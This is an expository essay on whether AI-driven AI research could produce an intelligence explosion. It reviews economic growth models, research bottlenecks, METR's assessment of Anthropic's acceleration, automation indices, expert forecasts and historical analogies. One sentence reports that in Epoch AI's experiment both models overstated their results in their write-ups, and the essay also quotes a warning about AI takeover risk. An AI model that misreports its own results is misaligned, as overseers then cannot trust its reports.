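Davidson and Houlden nevertheless expect a fast transition, because their simulation begins with a jump. They imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They estimate from surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The gain is much less than 900-fold because the extra researchers share the same computing power and partly repeat one another's work.

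The simulation also limits how far software can improve, and r falls steadily to zero as software nears that limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit by comparing machines with people. They suppose that the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations to train, while a human brain performs roughly 10^24 in thirty years of learning. Machines would then need to become about ten thousand times more efficient to match human learning. Davidson and Houlden allow for further gains because a brain sees little relevant data and evolution works under biological constraints. In total they allow 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, and they say that much of this is guesswork.

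With these inputs, the estimated chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year is about 60 percent. The estimated chance of compressing more than ten years into one is about 20 percent. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Much of that result comes from the initial jump in speed. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. An eightfold speed-up with no further acceleration would therefore produce eight years of software progress in one year, equivalent to four years of overall AI progress. Even at r = 1, years of progress could fit into months until software reached its ceiling. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but that seems too strict if full automation arrives suddenly. If it arrives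 gradually, earlier systems will already have made some of the easy gains. Davidson and Houlden's main conclusion still held when they modelled a gradual build-up.

### Total elasticity, and the 15 percent threshold

AI now does part of the research and people do the rest, so E is not proportional to A. Cunningham and colleagues handle this case with elasticities, which are the percentage changes in an output when an input changes by one percent. They draw the loop as a diagram of arrows, each with its elasticity, and ask how much faster software improves when its current quality is one percent higher.

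In their basic model, software quality affects its own improvement along two paths. The first is direct, because past discoveries make further ones harder or easier. The second is indirect, because software quality affects capability, which affects research. The strength of each path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total elasticity is the sum of the two paths. Progress accelerates by itself when the total is above 1. The growth law is a special case in which the direct path contributes 1 − β and the path through AI researchers contributes λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

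To quantify the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks, and also estimates how hard each benchmark is, so that readers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The score rises by about 4.5 points each time the computing power used in training doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software quality raises it by the same amount.

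The threshold assumes that software quality and research inputs both triple each year, which makes r about 1. Progress then keeps its pace if each doubling of software quality also doubles research effort. A doubling of software quality adds 4.5 points, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

The comparison figure of 9 percent comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling software quality would multiply research effort by about 1.5, but the loop needs it to double. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be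 only about 4 percent per point. The engineers' speed-up also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one input to research.

However, the 9 percent is an average over nearly two years, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with their other inputs unchanged, r would be about 2 and the threshold about 7 percent, below the reported 9. But effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Their conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is probably right, but other published inputs would reverse it.

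An index of general capability may also be the wrong measure, because the loop and the condition for its acceleration depend only on the narrow capabilities that improve AI research. Even so, the loop could stall after what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Once that process costs nothing, the total cost has halved and the spurt ends. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a model run faster on the same chips, and less with new model designs.

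### Why better researchers and more researchers are both needed

The growth law treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI points out that the law implies some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single quantity E with a range of research tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do.

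AI then improves in two ways. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the automated tasks come to take almost no computing power, but the tasks left to humans limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, so the workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. Each kind of improvement has its own returns to research. Both values must exceed 1 for an explosion, and the lower one determines the eventual speed.

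Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The return on efficiency is the ratio of the logarithms, 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. If research work is distributed across task lengths as in METR's test suite, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. The resulting return on capability is 3.45.

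Because these inputs are uncertain, he drew 200,000 random combinations of them. Both values exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

His ranking of the uncertainties is more useful. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. His sources for this rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The falling price of models that reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test suggests efficiency gains of about threefold a year, while the part of Gundlach's gains that does not depend on scale is only about 9 percent a year. AI companies know how much cheaper their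 own models have become to run, and publishing that rate would reduce the model's uncertainty more than publishing any other single figure in it.

Tadepalli's model leaves out two things that could change the answer. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on that task, which probably understates the effect. The model also includes only the computing power used to run AI researchers, although they need it for experiments too.

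### Bottlenecks inside the laboratory

If ten days of a 100-day project cannot be shortened and AI makes the other 90 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, about a fivefold speedup. If AI makes that work a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. It can never take less than ten, so the speedup can never exceed tenfold. In general, if a share f of the work cannot speed up, the whole speeds up by a factor of at most 1/f.

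The bound is exact for a fixed project, but laboratories can change what they do, for instance by replacing some of the slow work with more of the fast kind. In Tadepalli's model, leaving a tenth of the tasks to people caps the speed-up at tenfold only if research combines its tasks in fixed proportions. At his central value for how easily one task can substitute for another, the cap is about 370-fold. The share of tasks left to people may also shrink. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This result comes from a model, however, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

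Research judgement, or "taste", is the most commonly proposed bottleneck, and studies disagree about how good AI is at it. In one, experts rated AI-written research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers. Another followed four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in judgement and execution. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 include research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days but the model does not. Judgement also affects the other bottlenecks, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them.

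Training time also limits the pace of progress, since a large run can take three months or more. Davidson and Houlden tested its effect by assuming that whenever the pace doubles, the length of a training run has to halve, so that the laboratory spends some of its software gains on shorter runs. Software then has to double six times before the pace doubles, instead of five. They estimated the chance of fitting three years of progress into one at 56 to 57 percent with or without this assumption. But they assumed that runs can keep getting shorter. If Ord is right that each round takes some minimum time, training time would slow progress more as the pace increased. Laboratories can avoid part of the delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run.

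A shortage of data may also slow AI progress. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems better than themselves. In mathematics and programming, laboratories have got round this by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, a method that also suits AI research. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most apparent improvements in algorithms are really improvements in data. If so, some past gains, such as those from filtering training text, were one-off, though AI systems may be able to produce exercises for training later models.

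The most serious dispute is over computing power for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 on the final training runs of its models, and the rest on experiments. Large numbers of AI researchers would have to share that computing power, and the dispute is over how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments per researcher. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra chips add nothing. Above 1, either can largely replace the other. Davidson and Houlden assume exactly 1.

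In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model the two replace each other easily, and a software explosion looks feasible. When they allowed for experiments that have to grow along with the largest training runs, the elasticity of substitution came out at about zero. Better software does not relieve the compute shortage in that case. Each experiment needs less computing power, but the laboratory also uses the better software to train an effectively larger model, so the experiments have to grow too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with Cunningham, calls their findings inconclusive.

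There is some evidence that small experiments are enough. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and AI could look for better ways to do this. AI researchers surveyed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expected to work about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. If research needed labour and computing power in fixed proportions, they would slow down by 90 percent. Davidson and Houlden add that software has kept improving in recent years even though the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models has not risen, because those models have grown as fast as the supply of chips. The survey answers, however, are guesses about cuts in computing power, and they may not hold for an explosion, which would involve hundreds of times more labour on the same chips.

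A laboratory could measure directly how its research progress depends on labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their results, with AI systems replacing some of the people to reduce the cost. A company could also take a cheaper approach and ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

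## What has been measured so far, and what forecasters expect

AI companies hold most of the data that would show how strong the self-improvement loop is. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine some of its data. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up.

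### METR's study of Anthropic

METR received most of the data it asked for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists this data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement): scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, measures of training efficiency, counts of code, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews.

On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers made a looser judgement, based on everything they saw, that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

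The measured speed-up depends heavily on a few recent models. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace jumped once, in the spring of 2026, and otherwise stayed the same.

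METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the contributions are additive, AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level and other causes supplied the rest. METR thinks those other causes played a large part in late 2025. One candidate is a change in training methods. Epoch AI fitted several curves to progress since 2023 and found a speed-up on three of four measures. Two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model, so part of the speed-up it measured may reflect slow progress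 early on.

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because of that unusually low early growth and partly because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. It also gives reasons to suspect an underestimate. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR mentions signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that scores on the index have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Before the study, METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute.

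The researchers saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. They are not confident of this, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detail. The finding also does not rule out a limit on the speed of progress, since a shortage of chips for experiments could hold it to twice the old rate for years.

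Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, admitted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a road map". According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

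### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also publishes its own measure of how much of its research AI does, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the starting figure as under 1 percent in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

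These numbers need care because an AI graded the contribution of AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff carry out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If that model rated Claude's role too generously, the index would be too high.

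The 26 percent does not directly measure the gain in speed either. If those tasks had taken 26 percent of the working time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling in speed would have to come from the much larger share of work that people and Claude do together. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and that its autonomous contributions are still small.

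OpenAI has published data on how often its models finished internal research tasks without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. The models succeeded 86 percent of the time on tasks of under 15 minutes, and the task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time was also about 15 minutes. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, notes in a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion that the July result was about the same as the average since January.

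OpenAI's success rate stayed flat while Anthropic's measure of AI-led work rose from 1 to 26 percent over roughly the same months. The companies may really differ, but they also measure different things. An AI that needs one correction halfway through a task fails OpenAI's test but could still count as leading the task at Anthropic. OpenAI's staff may also have assigned harder work as the models improved, which would keep the success rate from rising.

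Two experiments in 2026 tested AI on research with less human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are poor evidence that they could have invented it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions on which the human authors had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

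These failures are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, where people still supply most of the direction. Kirgis's agents could do the engineering but not produce research that the authors accepted. The experiments are evidence against the idea that companies could already work as fast without people. But they cover only three research problems in total, and the models in Epoch AI's main test are no longer the newest.

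### Felt speed and measured speed

People who work with AI tend to report much larger gains than studies have measured. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

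METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, which suggests how quickly the tools had spread. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, the kind that would have shown the largest gains. METR (2026) reported that returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include no gain. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

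Reported gains inside the laboratories are far larger. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about fourfold in the spring of 2026 and, in informal polls in October, at about twelvefold. METR regards the October answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Redwood Research, explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be as well off if it gave up AI and every technical employee instead did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post's author considers a gain that large very unlikely.

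Counts of code give a less subjective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to convert this figure into a gain in research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and the two kinds of work combine in the standard way economists assume, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. If AI also writes almost twice as many lines for the same function, as it may have done in METR's first trial, the gain falls to about 2. Kwa estimates a gain of roughly 2.5.

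Researchers also need chips, so a company's progress speeds up by less than its researchers do. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, if computing power stays the same, research speeds up by the labour gain raised to the power 0.55. A gain of 2.5 then makes research about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. The match is encouraging but loose, since Kwa's figure is for the spring, METR's is for October, and the exponent is a guess. A real twelvefold gain would make research nearly four times as fast, which is above METR's upper figure of 3.

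| Group | Gain that people reported | Gain estimated in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers, early 2025 | About 20 percent faster | 19 percent slower (METR's trial) |
| Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | About 4 times as productive | About 2.5 times (Kwa, from code output) |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | About 12 times as productive | Models improving 1.9 times as fast (METR) |

The last row compares individuals with a whole company, so some gap is to be expected even if everybody answered accurately.

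### Would the loop sustain itself?

Naam accepts that AI is speeding up AI research, but disputes that this feedback loop will become self-sustaining. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. METR's doubled pace doesn't directly refute him, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress.

Suppose that the returns to research are exactly 1, that growth in staff and chips alone would improve software by 10 percent a year, and that each 1 percent of improvement adds half a percent to research effort. The 10 percent leads to another 5, the 5 leads to another 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20 percent a year. A loop at half the necessary strength therefore doubles the pace of improvement and holds it there. At a fifth of the necessary strength, it raises the pace by 25 percent, and at a tenth, by 11 percent.

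If Naam's "stronger" refers to this quantity, his estimate implies that AI should speed progress up by 11 to 25 percent, while METR's central figures imply about 70 percent. The low end of METR's range is close to Naam's estimate. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 9 percent per index point against a threshold of 15 percent, put the loop at a little over half strength, which is closer to METR. But the feedback takes time to build up, and a company that has just adopted coding agents also gets a one-time boost, so a weak loop could look strong for a year or two.

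Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's later evidence goes against this, although it rests partly on unreleased models that he could not have seen. According to Noahpinion's summary of their argument, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, but they accept that progress has accelerated. They argue that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last, and an economic model they estimated suggests that ideas in AI are getting harder to find.

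An explosion is possible even if each doubling of software quality takes more effort than the one before. Fully automated research accelerates as long as the effort needed less than doubles each time. Under the growth law, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one, which is 41 percent more at r = 2 and 2.4 times as much at r = 0.8. This ratio is hard to estimate from company budgets because spending on AI research includes chips, whose price and use have changed a great deal.

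The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing AI research to mathematics, where AI improved very suddenly. He says that much progress in both fields comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas, and that in both a machine can check the answers and practise thousands of times. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed and continues through nights and weekends, so he expects each automated researcher to do about fifty times as much in a week as a person.

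The weak point in the comparison is that testing a training method takes far more computing power than checking a proof, so fifty times as much thinking doesn't allow fifty times as many experiments. Epoch AI's October test comes close to the situation Patel describes, with a measurable goal and a budget for experiments, and the models fell far short. Patel could answer that models looked just as poor at mathematics shortly before they became good at it.

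Naam's other evidence is the gap between benchmarks and real work. METR's tests suggested that one Claude model could complete three-hour coding tasks 80 percent of the time. Naam extrapolates to between 4 and 11 hours for OpenAI's recent models, compared with 15 minutes on OpenAI's own research tasks. He grants that the tasks differ, so the gap of 16-fold or more is partly due to benchmark tasks being tidier. The gap is still a good reason to distrust forecasts that rely on benchmarks, and METR's 1.9 is based on a benchmark index.

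These disputes stem from a choice of method. Naam and the economists estimate the loop from past inputs and outputs, in years when people did nearly all the research. If AI's contribution changes abruptly, the old ratios may not apply. Patel extrapolates from a field where such a change has already happened, and has to assume that AI research is similar enough for it to happen there too.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

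Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he announced that he had changed his mind, largely because of how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. Two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil defended longer timelines in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto the same month that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

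Two surveys cover more people. The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Anthropic polled its own staff and American adults in August for *The AI expectations gap*.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
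| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Singularity, by merger with machines | 2045 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91 percent expect it by 2030 |
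| US adults, August 2026 | The same | 39 percent expect it by 2030 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

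Much of the spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. A Nobel-level discovery requires excellence in one field, while the institute's milestone requires it in every occupation on the list, so the date depends on the occupation that takes longest. The institute's medians also assume that the event happens this century, and its panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results that persuaded Patel. Erdil's two answers are compatible because an explosion is only one way to reach full automation, and he considers it the less likely way.

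Anthropic's staff and the public answered the same question, so differing definitions cannot explain the gap between them. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ over how fast it will improve. The staff have seen models that the public has not, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and some of them did not respond.

Patel's date for expert-level AI falls at the end of Vinge's window and a year after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. The institute's medians are about two decades later, close to Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Patel expects only about two years between AI that matches the best AI researchers and AI that matches the best experts in everything, because he thinks the first will quickly produce the second.

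Other forecasters extrapolate from recent trends. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. However, the index is only a few months old, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

Forecasts looking about a year ahead have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Naam says forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well do the same.

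## Physical and economic limits outside the laboratory

Drug trials, factories and power lines take years to complete, so daily life could stay much the same for some time even if AI progress speeds up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect this delay to be short. They argue that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that machines would then start building more machines. Many economists think the slowest parts of the economy will instead keep growth near its usual pace for decades.

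### From software to technology to industry

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens once AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. The number of human researchers rises by about 4 percent a year. If the trends of early 2025 continued, AI research effort would rise about 25-fold a year, because better training makes each system more capable and companies run more copies. Even in their cautious case, where power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade.

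They put this effort into the same growth law that researchers use for AI software, with A standing for technology in the whole economy. Their values, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, come from estimates of growth since 1930 and give returns to research of about 0.3. Technology in general is therefore far from sustaining its own acceleration, and any speed-up has to come from a continuing rise in the number of AI researchers. Making progress ten times as fast requires research effort to jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40 percent a year as ideas get harder to find, roughly a 600-fold increase over ten years. In the cautious case, research effort increases by far more, enough for over 300 years of progress in a decade.

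Research needs equipment, materials and time as well as thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this with a formula that gives thinking 70 percent of the weight and physical inputs 30 percent, and lets one replace the other fairly easily. Thinking then has to grow about 43 percent faster than if research depended on thinking alone, which changes their conclusion little.

MacAskill and Moorhouse credit a stronger objection to the economist Phil Trammell. If some experiments must be done in sequence, extra researchers eventually can only wait. In one version of this model, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear", but still think such rapid progress is more likely than not, since AI could spend the equivalent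 of millions of years of labour on choosing the best experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations.

They add that fast fields can make up for slow ones. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology might supply a century's worth of discoveries. This argument may hold for knowledge, but it's less convincing for the economy, because an industry that becomes very productive often shrinks as a share of output. Farming now accounts for less than 1 percent of US output after more than a century of enormous productivity gains.

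New designs have little effect until somebody builds them. At present, there are eventually too few people to operate additional machines. Robots that could replace those people would remove this limit, and factories could then make both robots and more factories. If a factory takes two years to build and three-quarters of factory capacity goes into making more factories, the stock of factories doubles every two and a half years. A $100,000 robot that worked five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year would pay for itself in under six months.

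The robots are the weak point in this argument, because it assumes they are about as capable as skilled manual workers. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expected rapid improvement. They also expect people to build the first good robots, so growth would start gradually. In Christiano's definition of a "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be unlike anything in economic history.

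Sunlight would not limit industry for a long time. People use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and solar panels on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much. Copper might run short much sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that those panels would need about 20 billion tons of it, while known and suspected deposits total 6.6 billion. Industry would have to extract copper from poorer ores or find a substitute.

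### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

Population growth is the best-documented case of a process that reinforced itself for centuries and then stopped doing so. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years. In their 1960 model, population would become infinite by 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they thought the human population could grow faster than exponentially because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population would cope better with nature and grow more quickly.

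In their equation, the yearly growth rate is almost proportional to the number of people. This is hyperbolic growth with b very close to 1, and its solution is:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when N becomes infinite. The exact date was partly showmanship, since the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining before that date.

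| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The forecast did well for over thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, while IBTimes UK says it began to lag in about 1993. The two accounts barely conflict, because the formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, very close to the true figure. The error then grew quickly, and by 2025 the formula's figure was almost twelve times too high.

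Von Foerster's population curve depended on a loop that Kremer later traced over a million years, in which more people have more ideas and more ideas feed more people, but the second step stopped holding. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had raised the population by keeping more children alive, not by making people want more of them. As fewer children died, parents had fewer children, especially once contraception and city life spread. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), dates the peak growth rate to the early 1960s, just after the forecast appeared. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

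The loop broke because richer people stopped having more children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. AI could restore this link. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, points out that the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas anyone with the money can build more data centres and run more AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their models, with better AI raising output, higher output paying for more chips, and more chips making better AI. A single company can already run a version of it by spending its revenue on chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop through the whole economy to be slower than the one through software.

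### A long acceleration and a long steady period

The economist Robin Hanson models the long record of growth as a few eras of steady exponential growth, in hunting, farming and industry, each much faster than the one before. Growth in his model speeds up in rare jumps, which can't be predicted from the steady growth within an era. In Kremer's model, growth speeds up continuously while the feedback loop between population and technology holds. Hanson's model is more compatible with a sudden AI era, but three eras are too few to predict when a fourth would start.

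US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no recent acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that the inventions of that period, from electric light and antibiotics to the internet, did not change the long-run rate. The blog's author, who edits the journal that published Jones's article, suggests that all these inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2 percent. Consistent with this view, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

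Steady growth in the past is weaker evidence against a future explosion than it appears, because people did the research throughout. It is stronger evidence against the idea that a powerful general-purpose technology speeds up growth by itself. Jones observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen by nearly as much.

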